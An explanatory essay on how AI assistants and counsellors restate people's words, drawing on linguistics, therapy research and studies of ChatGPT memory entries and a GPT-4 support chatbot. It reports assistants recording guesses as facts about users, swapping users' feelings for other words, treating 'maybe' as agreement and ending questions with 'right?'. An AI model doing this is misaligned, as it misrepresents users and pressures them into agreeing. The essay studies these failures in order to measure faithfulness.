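# How AI assistants change what users said when they restate it, and how to measure the change

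## What it means to restate someone's words

Much of what AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write is somebody else's words in other words. A user describes a problem, and the assistant opens its answer by describing the problem back. A user pastes in a draft and gets a smoother one. The source words are what the user actually said or wrote, word for word; a restatement is any text in which an assistant gives those words again in different ones. Restatements turn up in at least six places:

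- Replies: the assistant says what it takes the problem to be before answering.
- Summaries: the assistant condenses a conversation that other people may never read in full.
- Edits: the assistant rewrites a draft that the user will send under their own name.
- Memory: the assistant stores a short statement about the user, a memory entry, for later conversations.
- Compaction: a model-written summary replaces a long session history so that an agent, a model working through a task in many steps, can carry on.
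- Clinical notes: software turns a recorded consultation into an entry in the patient's file.

When a restatement appears in a reply, the user's own message is just above it, and the user can object. A restatement in a compacted history may have no reader except the model. Judging either kind requires first deciding what it should preserve, and there is more than one possible answer.

### Words, content and intent

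In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Someone passing this on to Paul could try to preserve Barb's words ("I have to work"), the content, meaning what the words literally say (Barb has to work), or the intent (Barb isn't coming). Paul needs the intent if he is counting chairs, but Barb's manager might care only about the content.

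*Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, gives the standard account of the gap between content and intent. In one of its examples, someone asks how a friend is doing in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. About prison, the speaker has strictly said only that the friend hasn't been there, but may have implied that he is the type to give in to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous. Grice calls this kind of implied meaning an implicature. Listeners work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, and so is saying something true, relevant and about as informative as the occasion needs, and then asking what would make an odd remark fit, though two sensible listeners can reach different answers.

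Working out what someone literally said takes some guesswork too. To understand Grice's example, "He is in the grip of a vice", a listener needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker said it, and whether "vice" means a bad habit or a workshop tool. Chat messages are full of words like "it" and "that", so an assistant usually has to settle a few such questions even to restate a message very literally.

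Grice uses intent in a narrow sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains it with the example of a driver at night who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognize that she intends him to believe this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. Without the third intention, a person hasn't meant something, however plain it is. Herod showed Salome the head of John the Baptist, but on Grice's view he did not thereby mean that John was dead, because Salome could see that for herself.

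This matters for assistants because a model can conclude a good deal about users that they never tried to convey. Short, misspelled messages at three in the morning may be good evidence that someone is exhausted, but the person hasn't told anyone that. Inferred intent is whatever the model takes the user to mean, want or feel beyond what the source words state. This notion is broader than Grice's because it includes the model's own deductions as well as what the user was trying to get across. The opening "you're saying that" fits only what the user was trying to get across.

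### Quoting and reporting

English speakers can pass on someone's talk by quoting it directly or by reporting it after "that". The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1990 that a direct quotation is a demonstration. The person quoting depicts the original act of speaking, or chosen parts of it, while an indirect report describes its gist. The University of Pennsylvania's *Notes on quotation, demonstration, and iconicity* illustrates the difference with a parrot named Polly that squawks "I put the cat food in the basement". It is true that Polly said, "I put the cat food in the basement", but not that Polly said that she put the cat food in the basement, because the indirect form credits her with a claim she hasn't made.

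Most restatements by assistants are indirect reports, which English speakers ordinarily judge leniently. *The interpretation of [+distal] in demonstratives and complementizers* gives the example of Sue, who grumbles, "Why is it always raining when I want to go out?" A listener may report that Sue said that it is raining. The report only has to match what her utterance entails, implies or takes for granted, and her question takes the rain for granted. But the report omits her exasperation and the fact that she asked a question. Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, challenge the assumption that a true "she said that" report gives the literal content of the sentence the speaker uttered. If they are right, a restatement can pass as a true report in everyday talk and still be a poor guide to that content. Someone checking restatements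 therefore needs a stricter standard than whether people would accept them in conversation.

One way to judge a restatement is to ask the original speaker. Capone, in *On the social practice of indirect reports*, proposes that the speaker should be able to accept a report as a fair paraphrase, without objecting to its content or style. That seems about right as an ideal, but in practice people approve things out of politeness or haste, and a user who never sees a compacted conversation history cannot object to anything in it.

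The choice between quoting and reporting also affects how well readers remember the exact wording. Eerland, Engelen and Zwaan (2013), in *The Influence of Direct and Indirect Speech on Mental Representations*, had people read very short stories that ended with either a quotation or an indirect report. The readers then saw a sentence and judged whether it exactly matched one in the story. Half the time it differed by a near-synonym, such as "totally exhausted" for "completely exhausted". Readers noticed the change more often after quotations. Their sensitivity score, which measures how well people tell the original from the altered version regardless of how readily they answer yes, was 1.88 after quotations and 1.55 after reports. When the experiment was repeated, the scores were 1.90 and 1.57. Each analysis included 188 people.

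The effect is modest and limited to wording. Quotation did not give readers quicker access to the situation the characters were talking about. The readers were also reading fiction, not users reading about themselves. Still, the result suggests that someone who reads "she said that she was exhausted" is less likely to remember the exact words later than someone who reads a direct quotation.

### Inferring and replacing

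No assistant could stick to only what the user said, because people leave things out when they talk. They are mostly right to, since one of Grice's maxims of conversation is to give no more information than the exchange requires. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) uses the linguists' term for this, underspecification, and distinguishes a user describing a task incompletely from a system failing to understand what the user wanted and why. An assistant can ask for a missing detail, but a misread motive is harder to catch because nothing appears to be missing.

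Users can't solve this problem by spelling everything out, either. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested models on prompts that included only some of 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, with an automatic check for each requirement. The models often met requirements that the prompt had left out, but they did so inconsistently, and this behavior was more likely to degrade when the model changed to a new version. Putting every requirement into a single prompt made performance worse, because the models had trouble following long, complex instructions. Newer models may well handle such prompts better, but few people with a one-line question will list all their requirements first.

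Inference is unavoidable, and users often want it. It becomes a problem when the inference replaces what the user said. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories that users had donated. One user had written, "Give me bands like Nirvana." An assistant that replies with a list of grunge bands may have guessed that the user enjoys Nirvana, but the guess does no harm, because the list is still useful if the request was for a friend's party. But ChatGPT also stored the entry "User likes Nirvana," which records the guess as a fact about the user that it can draw on in later conversations.

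An inference replaces the user's words when the assistant presents it as the user's own ("you said", "the user wants", or a first-person sentence in an edited email). It also replaces them when later steps have only the inference to work from, because the original words have dropped out of the model's context or sit in a log that nobody opens. A label such as "possibly" helps with the presentation but less with the lost source, since a later reader who sees "possibly hurt" still can't look up what the person wrote.

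In Grice's account, speakers can cancel an implicature, which means they can withdraw it without contradicting themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone tells a driver who is low on gas that there is a station around the corner. This implies that the station is open, but the speaker can add "but I don't know whether it is open." Speakers can't withdraw a literal claim this way. When a restatement turns something the user implied or left open into something the user claimed, the user can withdraw it only by contradicting the record.

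### Support levels and the four ways meaning moves

To grade restatements, Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o each memory entry along with the user's messages and had it rate, on a five-point scale, how well the messages supported the entry. A language model used this way is called a model judge. The examples below come from their data, and some are shortened.

| Support level | Source words | Memory entry |
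|---|---|---|
| 5, stated | "I already reverted the senate's ability to dissolve the house" | The user has reverted that ability |
| 4, paraphrased | The user is preparing for a job interview and needs questions to ask the employer | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| 3, inferred | The user asks what a sentence of Schopenhauer's means | The user is exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject |
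| 2, weakly supported | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
| 1, unsupported or contradicted | The user asks for a cover letter and uploads a file | The user's name |

The line between levels 3 and 2 is a matter of judgment. Asking about Schopenhauer counts as exploring Schopenhauer, while asking for bands like Nirvana only weakly supports liking Nirvana, and a different judge might have swapped the two ratings. The lowest level covers both entries that the source never mentions, which may be true, and entries that the source contradicts, which usually aren't. The name in the last row may well have been correct, but the judge could not see the uploaded file.

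That case shows that a support level is always relative to the source words used to judge it. For the same entries, Dash and colleagues found an average rating of 3.4 when the judge saw only the message that triggered each entry, and 4.25 when the judge saw the user's full history. A reported support level therefore means very little unless the report also says what the judge saw.

A larger gap in the scale is that it grades only the claims that appear in the restatement. Another user in the same data asked for "cheap meal suggestions" to have more energy during the day, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. The judge called this logically inferred, which is fair. But the restatement leaves out "cheap", which may have been the most important word if he was short of money.

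Support levels therefore need to be paired with a list of the four ways a restatement can change the meaning of its source. Addition puts in something the source lacks. Omission leaves out something important from the source. A change of strength makes a claim or feeling stronger or weaker, as when "I think it's the pump" becomes "it's the pump". This alters the speaker's stance, which is their position towards a claim and how strongly they hold it. A change of emphasis can keep every claim the same but use different words or put different things first, which alters the framing, the angle from which the reader sees the claims. Faithfulness is the degree to which a restatement says only what its source supports and keeps what matters in it.

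The four categories overlap, and researchers who annotate errors divide them into narrower ones. Dropping the words "a bit" is literally an omission, but it makes more sense to record it as a change of strength, because the reader will misjudge how strong the user's statement was.

### An invented example

Suppose a user sends an assistant this message, invented for illustration:

> My sister forgot my birthday last week and I'm a bit embarrassed about it. I'm not angry with her. Should I mention it before the family lunch on Sunday, or just leave it?

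Here are four restatements, also invented, in order of distance from the source:

- Near-verbatim: "Your sister forgot your birthday last week and you're a bit embarrassed about it. You're not angry with her. You're asking whether to mention it before the family lunch on Sunday or just leave it."
- Condensed: "You're embarrassed that your sister forgot your birthday, and you want to know whether to bring it up before Sunday."
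- Interpreted: "You don't want the forgotten birthday to make Sunday's lunch awkward, and you're not sure how to raise it with your sister."
- Hurt and reconciliation: "You're hurt that your sister forgot your birthday, and you'd like to make things right between you."

The near-verbatim version changes the pronouns and turns a question into a report of a question. It also keeps the easily missed ambiguity of "about it", since the user could be embarrassed at having been forgotten, at minding that, or on the sister's behalf. But an assistant could write this version just by repeating the user's words and adjusting the grammar, so it gives the user no sign that the assistant has understood anything.

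Every claim in the condensed version would count as stated or paraphrased, but the meaning has changed. The version omits "a bit", which changes the strength. It also omits "I'm not angry with her", so a person who reads only this version might reasonably wonder whether the user is angry, which the user took a whole sentence to rule out. It leaves out "or just leave it" too, so the question still allows for silence but no longer mentions it as an option.

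The interpreted version adds a worry about an awkward lunch, which is a reasonable inference from the user's question about timing. The harmful change is that the restatement has the user wondering how to raise the matter, when they had asked whether to raise it. Advice based on that restatement will offer opening lines for a conversation the user hadn't decided to have.

"Hurt", in the last version, is weakly supported. It is at best the assistant's deduction, because nothing suggests that the user was trying to convey hurt in Grice's sense. Still, forgotten birthdays do hurt people, "a bit embarrassed" could be an understatement, and denying anger doesn't rule out hurt. The wish to make things right has no support, and it presupposes that something has gone wrong between the siblings. The last version also leaves out the embarrassment, the denial of anger and the practical question about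 what to do before lunch, so the message is now about a damaged relationship.

The interpretation might be true, and a friend who knew the family might correctly say much the same thing. If the assistant asks "Did it hurt as well?", the user can say yes, no, or that they just want to know about Sunday. But if it stores "User is hurt by sister and wants to reconcile", then a month later, when the user asks for ideas for the sister's birthday present, the assistant may assume a rift that the user never mentioned.

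## How counsellors restate clients' words

A counsellor who hears about a forgotten birthday can restate it in much the same ways as an AI assistant. Researchers have been recording counsellors for decades, so there is good evidence about which restatements they choose. Most of it comes from conversation analysis, which studies recorded talk turn by turn, including pauses, sighs and overlapping speech, to see how each speaker responds to the previous one.

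### Gist, upshot and the answer that follows

In 1970 the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Harvey Sacks pointed out that people sometimes stop in the middle of a conversation to describe it, explain it, translate it or give its gist. They called this formulating. As Deppermann (2011) recounts, Heritage and Watson noticed in 1979 that it matters whether the person telling the news or the person hearing it does the formulating. Most later research has looked at the hearer. In this narrower sense, a formulation is a turn in which one speaker says what another speaker's talk amounts to.

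Heritage and Watson's best-known example comes from an interview with the "Slimmer of the Year". She says that she looked "a matronly fifty" at college, and that during a weekend alone she "almost jumped in the river" and felt life wasn't worth it any more. The interviewer answers, "You really were prepared to commit suicide because you were a big fatty."

Hak and de Boer (1996), in *Formulations in first encounters*, say that such a turn keeps some of what the other person said (preservation), leaves some out (deletion) and changes some of the rest (transformation). Kurhila and Radice (2023), in *Formulation*, an encyclopedia entry, apply a similar list to the slimmer. The interviewer drops most of her story, picks out the moment by the river and states outright what she had only hinted at. "Almost jumped" becomes suicide, and the matronly look becomes "big fatty". The interviewer also adds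 a "because", though the slimmer hadn't explicitly said that her weight was the reason. In an interview about slimming, that is the obvious guess.

That formulation is a gist, which condenses what she said. An upshot states something the talk implies. In another of Heritage and Watson's extracts, an interviewee says that "we" have never hesitated to take action where freedom is being abused. The interviewer concludes that there might be "another occasion on which you will use the law against unions". The interviewee replies, "Not necessarily against unions".

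After a gist or an upshot, the first speaker is supposed to confirm or reject the new version, and people notice if no answer comes. The speaker usually confirms it. Hak and de Boer explain that a rejection casts doubt on what both people had taken the conversation to be about, and may imply that the other person wasn't following. The client's next turn therefore gives a therapist an immediate check on the restatement, but one that is heavily biased towards agreement.

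### Turning a trouble into a therapy problem

The sociologist Kathy Davis was the first to argue that therapists can use formulations to change what a client's problem is. *The process of problem (re)formulation in psychotherapy* (Davis, 1986) follows a client who had difficulties with her situation as a full-time housewife and mother. Through a series of formulations, the therapist turned these into a personal problem: the client could not express her emotions openly and honestly. Davis divides the process into three stages and stresses how much work the therapist put into reformulating the problem.

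The two versions of the problem need different remedies. A woman who is unhappy with her situation might want a job, or a husband who does more at home, whereas a woman who can't express her emotions needs therapy. Feminist critics had complained that psychotherapy removes the social significance of women's problems and reduces them to personal shortcomings, and Davis wanted to show this happening in an actual conversation. She does so convincingly for one client, but a single case is little evidence of how often it happens.

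*Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) gives an example of a much smaller shift. A client says he wants more freedom, and when the therapist asks what for, he mentions sailing, walking and meeting people. She tells him he can have all those things, but that something in his life is serving a different purpose at the moment. Then she says "what you're saying is that when you get your life sorted out" and goes on to say that he wants to fill his days with things he loves doing. Half a second later he quietly says yes. Antaki and colleagues point out that she has turned a list of pleasures into a psychological policy. She has also added the condition that he sort his life out first, which he never says in the extract. That idea is much closer to her own remark a few seconds earlier, but she credits it to him with "what you're saying is".

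Hak and de Boer studied Dutch intake interviews, the first meetings at which a counsellor decides what kind of problem a client has, and found that therapists often change what a client said in two steps. One man said that he couldn't say no at work, that he had finally thrown everything out to the managing director, and that a great burden had lifted. The counsellor first offered a gist in everyday words, saying that a lot of tension had come off his back. The man agreed and added that at home, too, things came up that he would "just blurt out". The counsellor then asked whether this meant "that somehow you are an introvert", and the man accepted the label enthusiastically. The gist stays close to what he had said. The label is a professional upshot that relies on his agreement to the gist, and it doesn't obviously follow from his blurting things out.

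### Collecting facts

Therapists also formulate when they are only trying to get a history straight, and Antaki and colleagues call these formulations diagnostic. In one extract, the client has been having visions, and the therapist asks whether things are better at his parents' house and whether he gets fewer visions there. After a pause of 1.2 seconds, the client says that he doesn't get as many, because there are "more people to talk to, more things to do". The therapist replies that this "happens most when you're on your own" and when he has nothing to do. After another 1.2 seconds, the client says "yeh".

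The therapist keeps the client's two reasons, company and things to do, but reverses both and drops the parents' house. The client said where the visions ease off, and the therapist restates this as when they are at their worst, which is a reasonable inference but still an inference. The client only compared his parents' house with the rest of his life. He didn't say that being alone was the worst of it, and he might get even more visions somewhere noisy and crowded where he knows nobody. Antaki and colleagues argue that the new version emphasises the individual, mental side of the trouble, the side therapy can treat. The therapist has begun to prepare for treatment while appearing only to check a fact.

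Antaki and colleagues call this turn an upshot and later in the same discussion a gist, and they admit that the two are harder to separate than they look. Anyone labelling restatements should expect the same difficulty, because a good summary nearly always states something the speaker left unsaid.

In another session, a client who sleeps badly explains that a psychiatric nurse told her not to take her tablets after six o'clock because they are slightly stimulant, while her family doctor said they are not. As she describes when she took them the day before, the therapist interrupts. "One problem is no bedtime routine", the therapist suggests, and they could just call another problem "sleep". The therapist is practicing cognitive behavioral therapy, which at this stage needs an agreed list of problems, and a short label like "sleep" suits a list. But it leaves out the conflicting advice, which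 may have been what the client most wanted to sort out.

Therapists also sometimes tone down what clients say. A client describes a voice that calls him names, and says that it is menacing and "very nasty". The therapist replies that the voice doesn't speak in long sentences, then, but just repeats the odd word. Antaki and colleagues think this discretion helps to set aside upsetting material until the therapist has finished taking the history. But even if every word of the reply is true, it is badly out of proportion as a record of what the client reported, because it leaves out the menace and nastiness.

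### Different therapies reword differently

Some of these habits depend on the kind of therapy. Kurhila and Radice draw on a comparison by Weiste and Peräkylä, who analyzed 53 audio-recorded sessions of psychoanalysis and cognitive psychotherapy. They found four types of formulation, two of which occurred in both therapies.

| Type | What the therapist does | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | Repeats the client's own descriptions to pick out material that matters for the therapy | Both |
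| Rephrasing | Gives the therapist's version of the description, with the focus on the client's subjective experience | Both |
| Relocating | Proposes that the experience is connected with experiences at other times or places | Psychoanalysis only |
| Exaggerating | Recasts what the client said as something apparently implausible | Cognitive therapy only |

Of the four formulations, highlighting is the closest to quotation, although the therapist still chooses what to repeat. In an example of rephrasing, a manager describes a conflict with his staff, and the therapist describes his feelings as "anxious". The manager agrees in stronger terms, then talks about his experience at length.

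In an exaggerating formulation, by contrast, the therapist overstates what the client said. One client complained that her mother wanted her children to be humble and rejected all criticism. The therapist wanted her to question her mother's views, and restated the mother's attitude in such extreme terms that it sounded ridiculous. The client disagreed, apparently as intended. An unfaithful restatement can therefore be good therapy as long as the client is there to object to it, but the same sentence would be wrong in her file as a summary of what she said.

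Therapists can also change a single word. Rae, in *Lexical substitution as a therapeutic resource* (2008), examined one counselling session in which the therapist occasionally offered a different word for one the client had just used. He replaced her "a little" with "a lot", and another time her "do" with "pretend". In both cases she repeated his word and agreed. Rae argues that such substitutions correct the client, show her that the therapist is following closely, and encourage her to talk more openly about her feelings. Replacing "a little" with "a lot" also makes her statement stronger, and her agreement doesn't show whether he had noticed how bad things were or talked her into a stronger description.

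In an extension, the therapist continues the client's sentence, so that the two produce one grammatical statement. According to Vehviläinen, Peräkylä and colleagues, in *A review of conversational practices in psychotherapy*, therapists who do this claim some access to the client's experience. In many other settings, people avoid that claim and take care to show how little they can know of someone else's feelings. An extension can make a client feel deeply understood or confront her with something she hasn't recognized in herself. In both cases, it becomes harder to tell afterwards whether the thought was the client's or the therapist's.

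Vehviläinen and colleagues also separate formulations from what they call reinterpretations. A therapist presents a formulation as what the client said, and a reinterpretation as the therapist's own view. In the birthday example, "You're saying that it hurt" would be a formulation and "I wonder if it hurt" a reinterpretation.

### Simple and complex reflections

Coders have counted restatements more thoroughly in motivational interviewing than anywhere else. *Motivational Interviewing in the Treatment of Psychological Problems* (2025) describes the method as a way of communicating with people who are considering some action, to identify their own goals, motivations and plans. Counsellors who use it call a restatement a reflection, and Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) explain the two main kinds in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*. A simple reflection restates what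 the client has just said and adds little or no meaning. In a complex reflection, the counsellor guesses at something the client left implicit, or adds meaning or emphasis.

The boundary between simple and complex reflections is less clear in practice. In one example that coders train on, a client complains about a relative's third speeding ticket in three months and says, "I could just kill her." "You're furious about this" counts as a simple reflection, and "This is the last straw for you" as a complex one. In another example, a client who smokes is tired of being told what to do and says that nobody understands how difficult it is. Here "You are angry and frustrated" counts as complex, although, like "You're furious about this," it names an anger that the client hasn't named. Presumably the difference is how plainly the anger shows in the client's own words, which each coder has to judge.

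To keep their counts consistent, coders record a simple reflection when they can't decide between simple and complex. If a counsellor makes several reflections in one turn, the coder records only one, and marks it as complex if any of them was. A turn with four accurate paraphrases and one wild guess therefore gets the same code as a turn with one good insight. These rules work for describing a counsellor's style, but they don't measure faithfulness, because coders don't check whether the added meaning was true.

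Counsellors add meaning partly because they hope to hear change talk, which is anything the client says in favor of changing. In recordings of 92 college students with their eight therapists, change talk was significantly more likely right after both simple and complex reflections. It was also more likely after open questions and less likely after closed questions or when the therapist had just given information.

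Elliott and colleagues' meta-analysis pooled much more evidence, from 43 groups of clients (2,710 people), and found almost no relationship between therapists' reflections and good results, with an average correlation of 0.02. Most of the recent studies were of motivational interviewing for substance misuse. The correlation with what the client did next in the session was −0.01, based on 17 groups and 743 clients. Simple reflections did no better or worse than complex ones, and Elliott and colleagues suggest that a more speculative reflection may give the therapist more chances to get it wrong. Reflections of change talk looked slightly better, with a correlation of 0.12, but the margin of error ran from −0.08 to 0.31.

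The near-zero average should be interpreted with caution. When a study reported only that an effect was not significant, Elliott and colleagues entered it as exactly zero, which pulls the average down. More importantly, the studies counted reflections without rating their quality. Earlier meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and better results, so a skilled reflection may well help and a clumsy one may harm. In the case of the 92 students, a counsellor who has just heard change talk is likely to reflect it, and the client may then simply continue with more of it. Reflecting clients' words more often doesn't seem to help much in itself.

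### Therapy or control

Therapists can reasonably change what clients say about their lives, because most clients come hoping for some change. Conversation analysts followed one psychoanalysis in which a man in his forties complained that his mother had never encouraged him in athletics. The psychoanalyst suggested that he was really missing his father, who had left the family and become an alcoholic. After some silence, the client imagined his father whooping in support of him. The psychoanalyst then pictured the father as a respected member of the athletics club's committee. Two sessions later, the client brought up, unprompted, his shame about his father in the local community.

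The analyst went far beyond the client's words, and the client seems to have found something that mattered to him. A faithful summary of the complaint about the mother would not have led him to it. On this view, therapy works partly because each reply differs slightly from what came before, so that the events, the feelings about them and the relationship between the two people gradually shift.

The objection is that the therapist decides which way they shift. The housewife's situation and the conflicting advice about the tablets were both left out because they didn't suit what the therapist was doing. Antaki and colleagues add that the wording of a formulation hides this. A therapist who begins with "so" or "what you're saying is" seems to be repeating the client's own words, and the client may not notice the change. A therapy's success doesn't answer the objection, because a person can get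 better while believing a mistaken account of what was wrong.

Professionals who restate clients' words less don't necessarily exercise less control. Hak and de Boer compared the Dutch therapists with psychiatric nurses who were assessing patients in a crisis. A woman told one nurse that boys had used her all her life, and that radio and television had broadcast whom she slept with. He questioned her patiently and remarked only that it was strange. She agreed. Afterwards he told a colleague that she had "quite clear circumscribed delusional ideas". Another patient couldn't sleep in his room because of the traffic and the birds, and a nurse's report described him as a man who "pretends that he is not well". Neither patient heard the nurse's version, so neither could dispute it, as the client whom a counsellor called an introvert could have.

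### How clients resist, and what a yes is worth

Hak and de Boer found no case in their data in which a client flatly rejected a formulation. Clients usually resist less directly, by agreeing with a qualification, saying that they don't know, or not answering. Vehviläinen and colleagues report that clients respond to optimistic questions, which presuppose some strength or achievement, by playing down the implied compliment, moving away from it or making a joke.

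Elliott and colleagues describe a client, Paula, who is slow to reject her therapist's overambitious guess about why she feels like a failure. After a silence, she takes a deep breath and sighs, and another 8.8 seconds pass before she says no. A therapist who had taken the silence for assent, or had spoken to fill it, would have missed her answer. The article advises therapists to treat hesitation and lukewarm agreement as signs that they have missed the client's meaning. The advice is sensible, but a pause alone proves little. The man with the visions waited 1.2 seconds before his "yeh", and he had waited exactly as long before giving an answer of his own.

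Even a client who clearly says no may be rejecting only one detail of what the therapist said. In another of Antaki and colleagues' sessions, the therapist wants to find out whether a client is on the ward by court order, but avoids asking him directly. She asks whether he ended up there because he hit the person who took him to court. He says no, that was a different guy. He has corrected a detail she doesn't need, and she still doesn't know whether a court sent him. It would be a mistake to score his answer as a rejection of her whole statement.

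Weak agreement is worse evidence, because clients have many reasons for giving it. Hak and de Boer describe a woman who had said that she couldn't say no. The counsellor told her, "You are subassertive", and added, "If you understand its purport?" She said yes, which could have meant that the description was right or only that she understood the word. Hak and de Boer don't count her answer as a true confirmation. In their view she merely refrained from objecting, but the counsellor treated "subassertive" as a fact for the rest of the interview. They found bare answers like this mostly after professional labels, where the counsellor had moved furthest from what the client said, and far less often after formulations in everyday language.

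In a reprinted French consultation, a patient says she has a pain in her spleen. The doctor tells her that she isn't supposed to know where that is, and that the pain is in her stomach. She answers, "If you say so", which looks like agreement on paper.

Clients give much better evidence when they add something of their own. Bercelli, Rossano and Viaro (2008) distinguish passive responses, which add nothing, from active ones in *Clients' responses to therapists' reinterpretations*. The most informative are extended agreements, in which clients support their agreement with material from their own lives. A client who answers "Yes, and it was the same when my brother got married" must at least have understood the restatement well enough to think of another case.

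It still helps to check exactly what the person has confirmed. The slimmer answered the interviewer with "Yes, because I just didn't see anything in life" to look forward to. She agreed at once and explained why, so this is the better kind of agreement. But her reason was despair about the future, while the interviewer's was that she was fat. She neither repeated nor denied the interviewer's reason.

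Finally, clients learn how therapists talk. Hak and de Boer interpret the intake interview as partly teaching clients which experiences count and how to describe them. One woman in their study, who had taken assertiveness training about two years earlier, told the counsellor unprompted that she had "a very negative self-image". His report said that she had a negative self-image. Anyone who checked the report against her words would find that it kept her phrase, although she may well have learned it from whoever ran the training.

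## How chatbots and clinical scribes restate what people say about themselves

Chatbots that offer emotional support also restate people's troubles. Professionals who read the conversations find some of the same problems that researchers found in counselling. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built CRBot, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. It guides users through cognitive restructuring, a technique from cognitive behavioral therapy in which a person picks out a distorted thought, weighs the evidence for and against it, and tries to replace it with a more accurate one. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23, none with severe symptoms, had 95 conversations with CRBot. Four mental health professionals read the logs and commented aloud as they went.

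### "Embarrassed" becomes "tough"

When one user described feeling "embarrassed", CRBot summarized the experience as "tough". One of the professional reviewers objected that this led the user to think the experience had been tough, when "embarrassment is just that". The reviewer said that calling it tough brings in one's own idea of what embarrassment is like.

Replacing "embarrassed" with "tough" loses the kind of feeling. People are usually embarrassed about how they look to others, whereas "tough" could equally describe a bereavement or a week of exams. The change also adds some hardship, since a person can be embarrassed for a minute and then laugh about it. The loss matters more in cognitive restructuring than in ordinary conversation, because the next step is to find the thought behind the feeling, and "tough" removes the clue that "embarrassed" gives, which suggests looking for a thought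 about what other people noticed. A check of support levels might well miss the change, because most embarrassing experiences are unpleasant and "tough" would pass as a reasonable inference.

The reviewer's standard is strict. People often say "that sounds tough" to show sympathy, and a user may take it that way and keep talking about embarrassment. The wording becomes a problem when the rest of the conversation builds on "tough" as a summary of what the user said, especially since CRBot could have repeated the user's own word.

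In another conversation, a user was stressed about not completing enough work, and CRBot attributed the stress to dissatisfaction with their progress without asking what caused it. A reviewer wanted to know whether the user was nervous because they hadn't done any work or because they didn't believe they had done enough. A therapist would respond differently to these two worries.

CRBot also tended to treat "maybe" as a yes. One reviewer said that people who say "maybe" are often closer to no. Another said that some clients answer "sure, maybe" when they hear a healthier thought before they are ready for it, and that this is the moment to stop and explore their doubts. CRBot pressed on instead. It also ended some questions with "right?", and a reviewer thought anxious people would agree whether or not they believed what it said. A chatbot that does both can easily get users to agree to a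 restatement, so their agreement is weak evidence that the restatement is accurate.

This may be partly because Wang and colleagues instructed the chatbot to look for negative thoughts to correct. It sometimes treated ordinary anger at another person as something to challenge. As with Davis's housewife, the restatement fits the treatment being offered.

The reviewers liked much of what they read, including CRBot's questions, which one of them said were similar to the ones they would ask. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the 95 conversations contained a misreading, and the reviewers had no conversations with human therapists for comparison. GPT-4 is also an old model now. The examples are good evidence of what clinicians object to, but not of how often current chatbots do it.

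### Paraphrasing almost every time

Models almost always restate the problem when they write supportive replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the language of such replies into ten "tactics", including advice, questions and paraphrasing. It defines paraphrasing as restating something the other person said to show understanding of their situation, feelings or experiences, and gives the example "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed".

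In the first of two studies, three models and hired writers with a background in psychology replied to 101 Reddit posts from people looking for support. Human annotators marked each phrase that used a tactic, and different people rated how empathic the replies were.

| Writer | Replies with at least one paraphrase | Average empathy rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 4.14 |
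| Qwen2.5 | 97% | 4.20 |
| Hired writers | 91% | 3.71 |

The second study covered 1,000 posts and newer versions of the same models, and used a language model to mark the tactics. Paraphrases appeared in 95% to nearly 100% of the models' replies. The human replies in this study were popular comments that Reddit users had left under the posts, and they contained less paraphrasing. Of the commenters, 68% disclosed something similar from their own lives, compared with 17% of the hired writers. The difference between people and models therefore depends a lot on which people are studied, since those paid to write empathic replies to strangers paraphrase nearly as reliably as models do.

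Readers clearly preferred the models' replies, but paraphrasing can't explain much of that preference, because most of the lower-rated human replies contained it too. The ratings also don't show whether the paraphrases were accurate. The readers were rating replies to somebody else's post, and the person who wrote the post might have noticed a wrong emphasis that they missed. Annotators marked where paraphrases occurred but didn't grade their accuracy.

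More worryingly, only about 1% to 11% of the models' replies in the first study asked a question to better understand the person's situation or feelings. This is partly because each model was writing a single reply to a forum post, with no prospect of an answer, but the hired writers were in the same position and asked more. A model that nearly always states its interpretation of the problem and rarely asks questions gives the user little encouragement to correct it.

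The order of the tactics also matters. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a template that fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study, compared with 40% of the hired writers' replies. In this template, the reply opens by paraphrasing and validating the person's feelings, then moves on to advice and information, with further paraphrases that connect the advice to the person's situation. These later paraphrases show sympathy but also give the reason the advice suits the person, so if one is wrong, the advice may be wrong too.

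### Reflection or interpretation

These counts don't separate paraphrases that stay close to the source words from ones that add to them. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this distinction by sorting what therapists do into ten "moves", two of which cover most restatements. Shared understanding includes reflecting, paraphrasing and validating without adding a new explanation, as in "You felt trapped and overwhelmed, and then you shut down." Interpretation offers the therapist's own hypothesis about a meaning, cause or pattern, as in "I wonder if withdrawing protects you from the rejection you expect."

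This boundary differs from the one between simple and complex reflections in motivational interviewing, where a reflection can add meaning and still count as a reflection. Here, even a small inference is supposed to count as interpretation. One version of the instructions suggests a quick test, which is to ask whether the person could have said this about themselves. On its own, that test allows too much, because the user with the forgotten birthday could have said they were hurt but didn't. The coding manual is stricter and limits shared understanding to what the person has already said explicitly.

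Under another rule, summing up a link that either speaker has already voiced in the session counts as shared understanding. Suppose a therapist suggests early on that a client withdraws to avoid rejection, the client says nothing, and the therapist later mentions the link again. The first remark counts as an interpretation and the second as a reflection, even though the client never took up the idea. That may be a sensible way to describe what therapists do, but someone checking a record for faithfulness would want to know who first made the link.

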